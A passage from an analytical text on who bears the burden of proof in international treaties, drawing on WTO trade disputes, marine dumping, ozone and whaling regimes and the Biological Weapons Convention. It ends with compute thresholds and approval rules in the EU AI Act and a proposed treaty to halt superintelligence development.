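Because Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council could make it prove that it had disarmed. States that negotiate as equals have to settle the burden of proof in the treaty's wording, but they often leave it unclear. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have spent decades working out who has to prove what under such wording.

A WTO member that thinks another has broken the rules can ask a panel, usually of three trade specialists, to decide. Until 2019, either side could appeal to a standing court called the Appellate Body. The main treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids import bans and discrimination between trading partners. Article XX lists ten general exceptions, one of which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Like the BWC, the GATT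 restricts a type of conduct but leaves room for certain good purposes.

### Claim, presumption and rebuttal

In the mid-1990s the United States restricted imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India. It relied on a textiles treaty that let importing states temporarily protect their producers if they met certain conditions. India argued that this permission was an exception, and that the United States therefore had to prove it met the conditions.

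In *US – Wool Shirts* (1997), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected India's argument about the burden of proof. It started from the rule, applied by the ICJ, that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, and extended the rule to claims and defences alike. If one side produces enough evidence "to raise a presumption that what is claimed is true", the other side loses unless it rebuts the presumption. India therefore had to show that the US restriction broke the textiles treaty. It did, and the United States could not rebut the claim, so India still won the case.

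The judges contrasted this permission with the exceptions in Article XX of the GATT, which they described as "in the nature of affirmative defences". An affirmative defence excuses conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, as self-defence excuses an assault, and the party that relies on it has to prove it. In a GATT dispute, the complainant has to prove that a measure breaks a basic rule, and the defendant has to prove that an exception covers it. At either stage, once one side makes a prima facie case, the other has to respond.

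The judges wrote that "the burden" shifts once there is a presumption, but they did not say which burden they meant. The law professor John Barceló called their terms "disturbingly ambiguous" in an essay whose abstract appears in International Law Reporter (2008). When the evidence ends up evenly balanced, the complainant loses if only the burden of producing evidence has shifted, but the defendant loses if the whole burden of proof has. Barceló would prefer that the judges drop the terms "prima facie" and "presumption", according to an extract in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Barcelo on Burdens* (2008). Negotiators of a new treaty could instead specify that only the burden of producing evidence shifts to the accused.

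Panels can also be firmer than the ICJ with a defendant that withholds evidence. In a dispute over rice imports, Turkey repeatedly refused to answer a panel's requests for information, and the panel inferred some of the facts against it. Panels seldom do this, but the possibility gives a defendant a reason to answer. Serbia had much less reason to disclose documents in the genocide case, because the ICJ let it withhold them without any clear penalty.

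### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

A retreaded tyre is a used tyre with a new tread. Nobody in the dispute suggested that retreaded tyres are unsafe if they meet the proper standards, but they wear out sooner than new ones. Mosquitoes that carry dengue, yellow fever and malaria breed in waste tyres, and tyre fires give off toxic smoke. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres in 2000 and renewed the ban in 2004. The European Communities (EC), now the European Union, complained in 2005.

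According to the WTO Appellate Body's report in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), Brazil did not contest that its import ban on retreaded tyres was a prima facie breach. It argued that Article XX excused the ban because the ban protected health by reducing the risks from waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible". Both sides accepted that a state may choose its own health goals and how much protection it wants. The judges therefore considered only whether the ban served its goal and was "necessary", not whether Brazil was being too cautious.

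To decide necessity, the judges weighed the importance of the goal, the ban's contribution to it and the harm to trade. An import ban restricts trade as much as any measure can, so Brazil's ban had to make a "material contribution", not just a marginal one. The EC argued that the panel should have calculated how many waste tyres the ban prevented. The judges said such estimates would have been "very useful", but they accepted the panel's reasoning from assumptions it had tested against evidence. The panel reasoned that without imported retreads, Brazilians would buy new tyres, which last longer, or used Brazilian tyres that had been retreaded locally instead of thrown away. The ban was also part of a wider policy that required manufacturers and importers to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones.

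The EC then had to name a measure that would restrict trade less. In *US – Gambling* (2005), a dispute over American limits on online betting, the Appellate Body had held that the complainant must do this, and that the defendant need not begin by proving that no alternative exists. The defendant can then show that the proposed alternative would protect people less well, or that it is not realistically available because it costs too much or is too difficult. The EC named several alternatives, and all of them failed.

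| EC's proposed alternative | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| More retreading of Brazilian tyres, and a stricter ban on used tyres | Brazil already had these policies, and they worked together with the import ban |
| Collection and disposal schemes | Brazil already had them, and they deal with tyres only once they are waste |
| Landfill and stockpiling | Risk of fires, mosquitoes and, in landfills, leaking toxins |
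| Incineration | Possible toxic emissions |
| Recycling into asphalt and other products | Too expensive to absorb enough tyres |

The judges accepted the ban as necessary, but Brazil still lost because of how it applied the ban. Article XX does not protect a measure applied as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" or as a disguised trade barrier. Brazil had exempted certain retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after losing a case before a Mercosur tribunal. Brazilian courts had also let local firms import used tyres to retread, so a European tyre could enter Brazil before retreading but not afterwards.

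The panel had excused the Mercosur exemption because few tyres came in that way. The Appellate Body also looked at the reason for the exemption. It found that obeying a tribunal was rational but had nothing to do with reducing waste tyres, and worked against that goal "to however small a degree". It said much the same about the court orders. In the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Brazil Tyres* (2007), a comment on the earlier panel ruling observed that Brazil had essentially lost because it should have restricted trade more.

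This method could help in a dispute over a laboratory, because the judges compared Brazil's stated purpose with what it did and did not have to guess what its officials were thinking. The rule on alternatives would also spare an accuser from ruling out every peaceful use of a stock of anthrax. The accuser could propose that the laboratory test its vaccines with 12 grams instead of 60, and the laboratory would have to explain why that would not work. But the EC could propose alternatives because Brazil had published its policies. An accuser that knows little about a secret laboratory would find this much harder.

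### Permissions that are not defences

A state has to prove that it qualifies for a permission only if judges read the permission as a defence. In the wool shirts case, the Appellate Body called the temporary protection for textiles "a fundamental part of the rights and obligations" of WTO members. Judges had to respect the balance the negotiators had struck, so the complainant bore the burden of proof. The word "except" does not necessarily turn a permission into a defence. The textiles treaty used it when referring to this permission, but the United States argued that it only meant "unless", and the judges agreed with the United States about who bore the burden.

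*EC – Hormones* (1998) concerned a European Communities (EC) ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO rules require states to base food safety measures on international standards, but let them choose stricter protection if they have a scientific justification. The panel treated this as an exception and made the EC prove that it qualified. The Appellate Body disagreed because it regarded the choice of stricter protection as a right. It held that a complainant must still make a prima facie case even if it calls a provision an exception. The EC lost anyway because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

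In *EC – Tariff Preferences* (2004), the Appellate Body divided the burden of proof between the complainant and the defendant. The GATT requires a state to charge all members the same tariffs, but a 1979 decision called the Enabling Clause lets richer states charge less on goods from developing countries. The EC gave extra tariff cuts to 12 countries because of their problems with illegal drugs, and India complained that it was not among them. The Appellate Body classed the Enabling Clause as an exception, but thought it too important for a complainant to show only that tariffs were unequal. India had to identify the conditions it thought the EC had failed to meet, and the EC then had to prove that it met them. The EC could not, partly because its list of countries was closed and had no criteria for adding others.

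| Permission | Who has to raise it | Who has to prove the point |
|---|---|---|
| General exceptions in GATT Article XX | Defendant | Defendant |
| Lower tariffs for developing countries | Complainant | Defendant |
| Stricter food safety measures | Complainant | Complainant |
| Temporary protection for textiles | Complainant | Complainant |

These results would have been hard to predict from the treaties' wording. One sentence in each treaty naming the party that had to prove compliance would have settled the question.

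### When a state invokes its security

Article XXI of the GATT, reprinted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or take place "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" make the clause partly self-judging, because they leave a decision to the state invoking it.

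The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first to rule on how much discretion the security exceptions leave to the state invoking them. Russia had restricted goods crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. WITA's *The WTO Panel Report on Article XXI* recounts that Russia did not answer Ukraine's factual or legal arguments and told the panel that the panel had no jurisdiction over security matters.

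The panel found that it had jurisdiction, and it decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It let Russia define its own security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, as long as Russia acted in good faith. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), this meant the restrictions had to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting those interests. The extracts in Global Trade Relations' *Russia* show that the panel wanted to stop states from re-labelling ordinary trade interests as security interests. Russia had not spelled out its interests, but the panel accepted its defence because its conflict with Ukraine was close to the "hard core" of war.

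Plausibility is an easy test to pass. In *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), Pramila Crivelli and Mona Pinchis-Paulsen found obvious economic motives for the Russian restrictions and thought these motives cast doubt on Russia's good faith. They also noted that the ruling left open whether a state would have to prove more when the emergency was less like war.

The American steel cases were much further from war. In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. The United States (2018) told the other members that a panel could only note that the country had invoked Article XXI. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States in four cases, according to Third World Network. In the case that China brought, the panel did "not find, based on the evidence and arguments submitted", that the United States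 had acted in time of war or emergency (WTO (2022)). The defence failed because the evidence did not establish an emergency, and the panel did not have to find that there was none. Any doubt therefore counted against the state relying on the exception.

The United States still maintains that the clause is wholly self-judging. USTR (2025), the US trade representative's office, wrote that essential security involves "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". In March 2026 the US paper *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to adopt an official interpretation under which each state would also decide whether the war or emergency exists. The paper's best argument is that litigation is futile, since no government will give up a measure it considers vital just because a panel objects. But under this interpretation a state could excuse almost any trade barrier by citing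 security. The United States has already cited security to justify duties on steel from Norway, a NATO ally.

In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested that a state harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks redress for lost trade benefits without alleging a breach. A government using the exception could then keep its secrets and its measure but might have to compensate its trading partners. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports this, since the security section of the administration's 2026 paper does not mention it.

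### Appeals that nobody can hear

A panel report normally becomes binding unless a party appeals. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear an appeal, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A defendant that loses can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did with the steel rulings in January 2023.

On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States again refused. It said that the body had created new rights and obligations, and referred to a list of 56 examples, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. In October, members discussed making panel reports final. Trade β Blog's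 *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that the ministerial conference in March produced no meaningful outcome and that members do not even agree on what needs reforming.

Who wins before a panel still depends on the burden of proof. But a losing defendant can keep its measure by appealing, unless it has agreed to arbitration, and in that respect trade law has moved closer to the BWC.

### Is peaceful purpose part of the BWC's ban or an exception to it?

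If peaceful purpose is an exception to Article I of the BWC, an accuser only has to prove that a laboratory holds anthrax, and the government must then justify holding it. If the lack of a peaceful purpose is instead part of the ban, the accuser has to prove that too.

The comparison with trade law supports requiring the accuser to prove that a stock is unjustified. Article XX of the GATT excuses measures that other articles forbid, whereas a justified stock never breaks Article I(1) of the BWC. The CWC's phrase "except where intended" looks more like a defence, but the wool shirts case shows that the word "except" does not settle who bears the burden of proof.

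Possession of dangerous microbes should also not count as a prima facie case because most laboratories that hold them are innocent. Import bans, by contrast, restrict trade by design, so it is fair to make a state justify one. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories hold such microbes and ten of them work on weapons. If possession alone made a prima facie case, an accuser could demand a justification from any of the 10,000, although 99.9 per cent had done nothing wrong. Russia's long lists of questions in 2022 show how an accuser could exploit such a rule. A smaller share of nerve agent holders are innocent, so the CWC's stricter rules for them are reasonable.

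The government still has most of the evidence, however, and the tariff preferences case suggests a compromise. The accuser would have to identify what is wrong with the peaceful explanation, for instance that the laboratory has 60 grams of material when its trials need only 12, and the government would then have to prove that it needed the rest. Neither the existence of a stockpile nor a bare claim that it is for vaccines would be enough to win. The BWC's parties would have to adopt this as a new rule, because Article I does not divide the burden this way.

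Article I also has no equivalent of "which it considers necessary". The wording therefore doesn't support a government that claims to be the only judge of its own biodefence needs, though in practice no court can overrule it. If states ever accepted outside review, the plausibility test from the transit case might suit biodefence. A government could keep its intelligence about threats secret and choose its own defences, while reviewers checked whether its stocks could plausibly serve those defences. Six kilograms of anthrax for four small vaccine trials a year would fail that test, but sixty grams would probably pass, even if the government secretly meant to grow more from them for a weapon.

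## When do environmental treaties require justification first?

Under trade rules, a state usually acts first and has to defend itself only if another state brings a case. Some environmental treaties instead prohibit dumping a waste or producing a controlled chemical until someone has shown a good enough reason, and the activity stays prohibited if the reason remains in doubt. The CWC is less strict even for nerve agents, because a state must declare a new facility in advance but doesn't have to wait for approval.

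The usual reason for putting the burden on the applicant is the precautionary principle. Proof of harm may come only after the harm is irreversible, and the applicant both profits from the activity and knows most about it. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a wrong refusal would do. Suppose that letting a harmful waste into the sea is 19 times as bad as sending a harmless one to a more expensive landfill. An official should then refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 5 per cent, so it makes sense to make the applicant remove the doubt. If a refusal could itself lead to deaths, the case for reversing the burden is weaker. Since the pulp mill judgment, a treaty also needs to state any such reversal expressly.

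### Dumping waste at sea

In 1972 governments adopted two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the Oslo Convention for the north-east Atlantic and the London Convention for the whole world. Both banned the dumping of listed substances, those considered most dangerous, and let national authorities license most other wastes. Article 10 of the Oslo Convention, formally the *Convention for the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping*, required an authority to find out what a waste contained before issuing a permit. But applicants had no general duty to prove a waste harmless, so uncertainty about an unlisted substance tended to favour dumping.

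In 1987 ministers from the North Sea countries agreed to stop dumping industrial waste there after the end of 1989. But a country could continue, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament, if it had no practical way to dispose of the waste on land and could show the Oslo Commission, which ran the Oslo treaty, that the material caused no harm in the sea (Hansard, 1989). In 1989 the Commission agreed on a procedure for showing this, known as prior justification.

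Read literally, the second condition required a country to prove a negative, as Iraq had to. But the task was easier than Iraq's, because the waste existed and scientists could sample and test it.

The agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament the same day that Britain had submitted three wastes under the exception, totalling 51,000 tonnes a year (Hansard). Thatcher maintained that Britain was fully meeting its agreements and that there was no international deadline for ending sea disposal. The exception therefore let a government claim to respect the ban while asking to continue dumping, though it did have to ask and to tell other governments how much it wanted to dump.

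Industrial dumping in the north-east Atlantic ended by the end of 1995, according to the entry on the Oslo Commission in FishBase, a database about fish. The new burden of proof was probably only part of the reason. In *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea*, Parmentier (1999) presents the campaign against dumping as a case of outside groups intervening in international affairs. He had campaigned against dumping for Greenpeace since 1978, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. Campaigners also have something specific to oppose when a government has to name its wastes.

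### The reverse list

The London Protocol of 1996 applied a similar idea worldwide. Its text appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016). Under Article 3, states must take preventive measures when they have "reason to believe" that a waste is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence. Article 4 then bans the dumping of everything except the materials in Annex 1. The original annex had seven entries:

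- dredged material;
- sewage sludge;
- fish waste;
- ships, platforms and other structures;
- inert geological material;
- natural organic material;
- bulky items such as steel and concrete, from places like small islands that have no other way to dispose of them.

This is a reverse list, because it names what is allowed. Like the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, it covers substances invented after it was drafted. But a state with a new kind of waste must first persuade the other parties to amend the list, whereas a state with a new pathogen can claim a peaceful purpose at once. The parties added carbon dioxide for burial under the seabed in 2006 and voted to remove sewage sludge in 2022.

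A material's place on the list only allows someone to apply for a permit to dump it. A port that wants to dump mud from its harbour, for example, must first help identify and control whatever is contaminating the mud. Its application must show that it has considered re-using, recycling or treating the mud, and the authority must refuse a permit if one of these is possible without undue risk or disproportionate cost. The port must also describe the mud in detail, and may not dump it if the description is too poor for a proper assessment.

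The authority then compares any contaminants with a national "Action List". Mud above the upper limit cannot be dumped at sea unless treatment makes it acceptable. Mud below the lower limit, if the state has set one, is of little concern, though the port must still consider the alternatives to dumping. Mud between the two limits needs a closer assessment. This middle band is a better design than the single threshold that the BWC's negotiators argued over, because crossing a limit can increase the evidence an applicant needs without deciding the case.

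The last steps are to choose a site and predict the effects. Under Annex 2, the authority should not consider an option further if it lacks the information to determine that option's likely effects. Permits must include monitoring requirements, and authorities should review permits regularly in light of the monitoring results. *Guidelines for the Assessment of Wastes or Other Matter (1997)* likewise calls on authorities to take account of uncertainty about effects on the sea.

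Precaution can also be a reason to allow dumping, since waste kept out of the sea has to go somewhere else and may do harm there. The Protocol therefore requires a comparison of the risks of dumping with those of the alternatives, and forbids states from simply moving damage from one part of the environment to another.

The London Protocol's main weakness is that each state's own authority decides whether to allow dumping. A government may be judging an application from its own port, and the other parties usually see only its reports. They can ask for arbitration if a dispute lasts more than 12 months, but the mud may have been dumped by then. The Protocol puts a heavy burden on applicants, but they only have to satisfy a national authority, whereas the Oslo procedure required a government to make its case to an international body.

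### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had to stop producing halons, used in fire extinguishers, by 1994 and most chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996. The parties could exempt uses they agreed were essential, and in 1992 they adopted a test for such uses. A use is essential only if it has no feasible and acceptable alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Even then, the parties may allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

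A company has to convince its government to nominate the use on its behalf and state the quantity and the year. A standing panel of technical experts reviews the nomination, and a meeting of all the parties decides. If the parties don't approve it, the ban applies. An approval usually lasts only a year or two, after which the government has to justify the use again.

The parties began strictly, approving no new halon production in rich countries for 1994, because most uses had alternatives and recycled stocks could supply the rest. They were more generous with CFCs for asthma and other lung disease inhalers, since a wrong refusal could have killed patients. Inhalers soon accounted for nearly all the exempted CFCs, at more than 10,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s. As manufacturers developed inhalers with other propellants, governments asked for less, and the last inhaler exemption allowed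 China less than 200 tonnes for 2015. Small laboratory uses have a standing exemption, so thousands of laboratories don't have to apply separately.

The test for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil, was looser. A government could obtain a "critical use" exemption if losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption and no feasible alternative was available. For 2005, the first year of the ban in rich countries, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Much of the difference came from the wording of the test, since the procedure was similar and economic disruption is much easier to show than a need for medicine. These exemptions also shrank as alternatives improved, and the American ones for 2016 were below 1 per cent of the 1991 level.

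### Whales and scientific permits

The 1946 whaling treaty lets each government judge its own applicants for research permits. Under Article VIII, a government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, and the zero limit took effect for it after the 1986–87 season. In the 1987–88 season Japan began hunting in the Antarctic under scientific permits, and it killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005 it started a larger programme, JARPA II, over which Australia took Japan to court in 2010.

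In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that the words "thinks fit" let a government refuse a whaling permit or attach conditions, but that whether the killing is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court also expected Japan, which had issued the permits, "to explain the objective basis" for its decision.

The judges asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They did not define science, rank the aims or ask whether Japan had chosen the best methods. They accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research and that some of its data, such as stomach contents, required dead whales, so the dispute was mostly about how many whales Japan killed.

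| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, then about 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

Japan blamed a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists for catching fewer minke whales than planned. The judges thought sabotage could explain part of the shortfall, but the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. Japan also argued that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research lasted longer or accepted less precision. This weakened its case by suggesting that it had never needed 850 whales a year.

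Japan's failure to catch many fin and humpback whales hurt its case more. It had justified doubling the minke catch partly by its plan to model how the three species compete for food, yet it changed neither its aims nor its targets when it caught almost no fin or humpback whales. It had also calculated the minke sample size for a six-year study and the other two for a twelve-year study. A shorter study needs more whales each year, and Japan gave inconsistent reasons for choosing six years. By 2014 it had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of those whales.

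### Why officials' motives did not decide the case

Australia had evidence about Japan's motives. In 1983, after the vote for a moratorium, a Japanese official said the government's goal was to ensure that whaling continued "in some form or another". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

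The judges refused to base their decision on such statements. States often pursue several goals with one policy, so an official's commercial motive does not make a research programme unlawful. But a commercial motive cannot justify killing extra whales either, because "the research objectives alone must be sufficient". A government may sell the meat, as the treaty allows, but may not fund the research by killing more whales than are reasonably needed for the science.

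This is close to the objective reading of the BWC. A laboratory that told other governments it needed 12 grams of anthrax and kept 60 would have to explain the difference, whatever its director had said in private. The test also compares a plan with what happened later, which makes a cover story harder to maintain. The test is limited because the state chooses the aims. A government that wanted 60 grams could write a research plan that required 60 grams, and the judges would not ask whether the research was worth doing.

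### Did the judges reverse the burden?

The Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four, concluding that the evidence "does not establish" that the programme was reasonable for its aims. Under the ordinary rule on proof, Australia should have had to prove that the programme was unreasonable.

In his dissenting opinion, Judge Abraham (2014) objected that the Court had treated Japan "as if" it had to prove itself right. He would have presumed good faith and ruled against Japan only if its methods plainly did not suit its aims or its sample was manifestly excessive. In his view, the majority had found flaws and unanswered questions, but "doubts are not proof". He noted that Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, had himself calculated a sample size of about 900 minke whales.

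Owada (2014), in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, thought that Australia should have had to show that Japan's research was unreasonable, and that a charge of bad faith would need "conclusive and indisputable evidence". He traced the majority's test to a WTO decision on hormones in beef, where the judges checked only whether coherent reasoning and respectable science supported a state's risk assessment. In his view, the ICJ borrowed the test's wording but then assessed the science itself. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, rejected "reasonableness" as a standard because it came from outside the treaty.

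Abraham is right that the majority never showed what the correct number of whales would have been. But Walløe's calculation does not justify the programme, because he also admitted that Japan had not always explained its sample sizes clearly. Only Japan knew how it had reached them. When a judge asked what research it had done on non-lethal methods, Japan produced a one-page summary from 1997 and an unpublished paper about its earlier programme. As in the Diallo case, it was fair to expect documents from the government that should have had them.

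The majority's main fault was leaving the rule unclear. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argued that a court that reverses the burden must give explicit reasons, and another contributor accepted that this criticism was possible. The judgment can be read as shifting only the burden of production, with Japan losing because its answers were poor, or as placing the whole burden of proof on any state that relies on Article VIII. The WTO's wool shirts ruling left the same ambiguity.

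### What Japan did next

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II and grant no more under that programme. Japan complied and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it started a new research programme there, fixed at 12 years, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60 per cent fewer than before. Shortly beforehand, it had changed its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea, so Australia could not easily bring a second case. In December 2018 Japan announced it was leaving the Whaling Commission. Since July 2019 it has hunted commercially in its own waters and has stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

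The judgment reduced the catch, and the new plan answered some of the judges' criticisms. But once a court began checking its reasons, Japan first avoided the court and then left the treaty that required it to give them. States will not accept a heavy burden of justification for long if they can easily leave the treaty.

### Who decides, and when

| Design | Who decides | When | What happens if doubt remains |
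|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo procedure | The applicant's government must convince an international commission | Before dumping | The ban applies |
| London Protocol | A national authority | Before dumping, with later reviews | The authority should refuse |
| Montreal Protocol | All the parties, after expert review | Before production, usually every year or two | The ban applies |
| Whaling treaty | The government that issues the permit, and possibly a court later | A court ruled after more than eight years | Whaling continued until the judgment, then the doubts counted against Japan |

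In the whaling case, the timing of Japan's justification mattered more than the burden of proof. Even if Japan bore the whole burden in court, it killed some 3,600 whales before anyone could make it stop. Under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, Japan would have had to justify its quota to the other governments every year or two, and its poor explanation for the six-year period would have come up at the start. That procedure causes delay and exposes decisions to politics. Many members of the Whaling Commission oppose all whaling and might have refused even a sound research plan. The Montreal Protocol reduced this risk by having technical experts report before governments voted.

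### Secrets, and applicants who hide

One could object that advance justification is easier to require for waste, inhalers and whales, because the applicant reveals no military secrets. A government that had to justify its biodefence work in advance might have to disclose which attacks it fears and which of those it cannot yet stop.

The London Protocol supports the objection, because governments accepted a strict burden for ports and factories but not for their navies. Article 10 exempts vessels with sovereign immunity, which include warships. Each state promises only to make sure that its own such vessels act consistently with the Protocol's aims, though it may choose to apply the full rules to them.

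Despite secrecy, these rules still applied to some military uses. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but they had to rely on recycled stocks because the decision to approve no new production covered them too. The United States nominated a few tonnes of solvent for the Air Force's Titan rockets. The CWC also requires states to declare in advance the facilities where they make nerve agents for protective purposes. These cases suggest that a government can often justify a quantity without revealing much. For example, it can state that it runs four vaccine trials a year and needs 12 grams. Justifying a new vaccine-resistant strain would be harder, because the reason for making it might be secret intelligence about an enemy.

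Deception is a bigger problem than secrecy, because prior justification tests only the activities that people apply for, and nobody would apply to run a secret weapons laboratory. The Montreal Protocol had the same problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. The following year, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. No government had nominated this production, so the expert panel's reviews could not have found it. Scientists found it because CFCs stay in the air for decades and monitoring stations can measure them, whereas a hidden stock of anthrax gives off nothing that a distant station could detect.

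## Who carries the burden in current AI laws and proposals?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so a large training run should be easier to find than a freezer of anthrax. Engineers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, a run will take. Several AI laws and proposals use that number to decide when a developer has to explain itself. They differ on whether it must do so before training or only after an accusation, and on which side loses when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

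### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the burden on companies. Its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, an online copy of the Act. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with high-impact capabilities. The regulator presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has those capabilities, so it doesn't have to prove them case by case, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official summary.

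Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the company cannot demonstrate its case, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the arguments and treat the model as one with systemic risk. The company therefore has the burden of proof.

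The consequences for a company that loses that argument are fairly mild. It must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can still sell it. As with the 1997 proposal to make BWC parties declare toxins above 5 milligrams, crossing the threshold creates duties without making anything illegal. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class, but then the Commission has to justify the decision.

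In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to make it easier to implement. The Commission's summary of Article 51, which refers readers to the Omnibus, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations.

### A treaty with inspectors at the data centre

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule for states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects human extinction if companies use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China.

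Under Article IV, each state would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to report to the coalition's technical staff beforehand and give them supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Either could demand changes or refuse, and could refuse solely because they had insufficient access to the data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, much as the London Protocol allows only listed materials to be dumped. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval.

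These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A company training a similar model today would face no presumption in Europe, but the MIRI draft would ban the training even if the company showed that the model was safe.

The draft also limits what a secret project could do by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, a hidden cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit and about twenty to reach the European threshold.

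The exceptions are the closest parallel to the permitted purposes in the weapons treaties. The technical staff could allow larger runs, under supervision, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. For smaller runs of this kind, they could grant a "presumption of approval", which would favour the applicant. But the draft gives no standard for overcoming that presumption, and Article IV still lets either country's inspectors withhold approval and sets no standard for how good their reasons must be.

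Under Article III, an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would approve challenge inspections and could act only by consensus. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which an accused state cannot do under the CWC. The two countries would also verify each other's conduct independently, which would partly make up for this.

### When a threshold goes out of date

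Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train when lawmakers chose the threshold, an equally capable model would take about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. The European presumption would not cover the later model, and the Commission would have to make the case for adding it to the class. A fixed threshold therefore moves the burden back to the regulator over time.

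The AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical staff could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the Executive Council would have to agree for the change to last more than 30 days. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Without that restriction, if training methods improved threefold each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years to keep pace, and inspectors would eventually have to check even very small clusters.

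### Bans that last until a condition is met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

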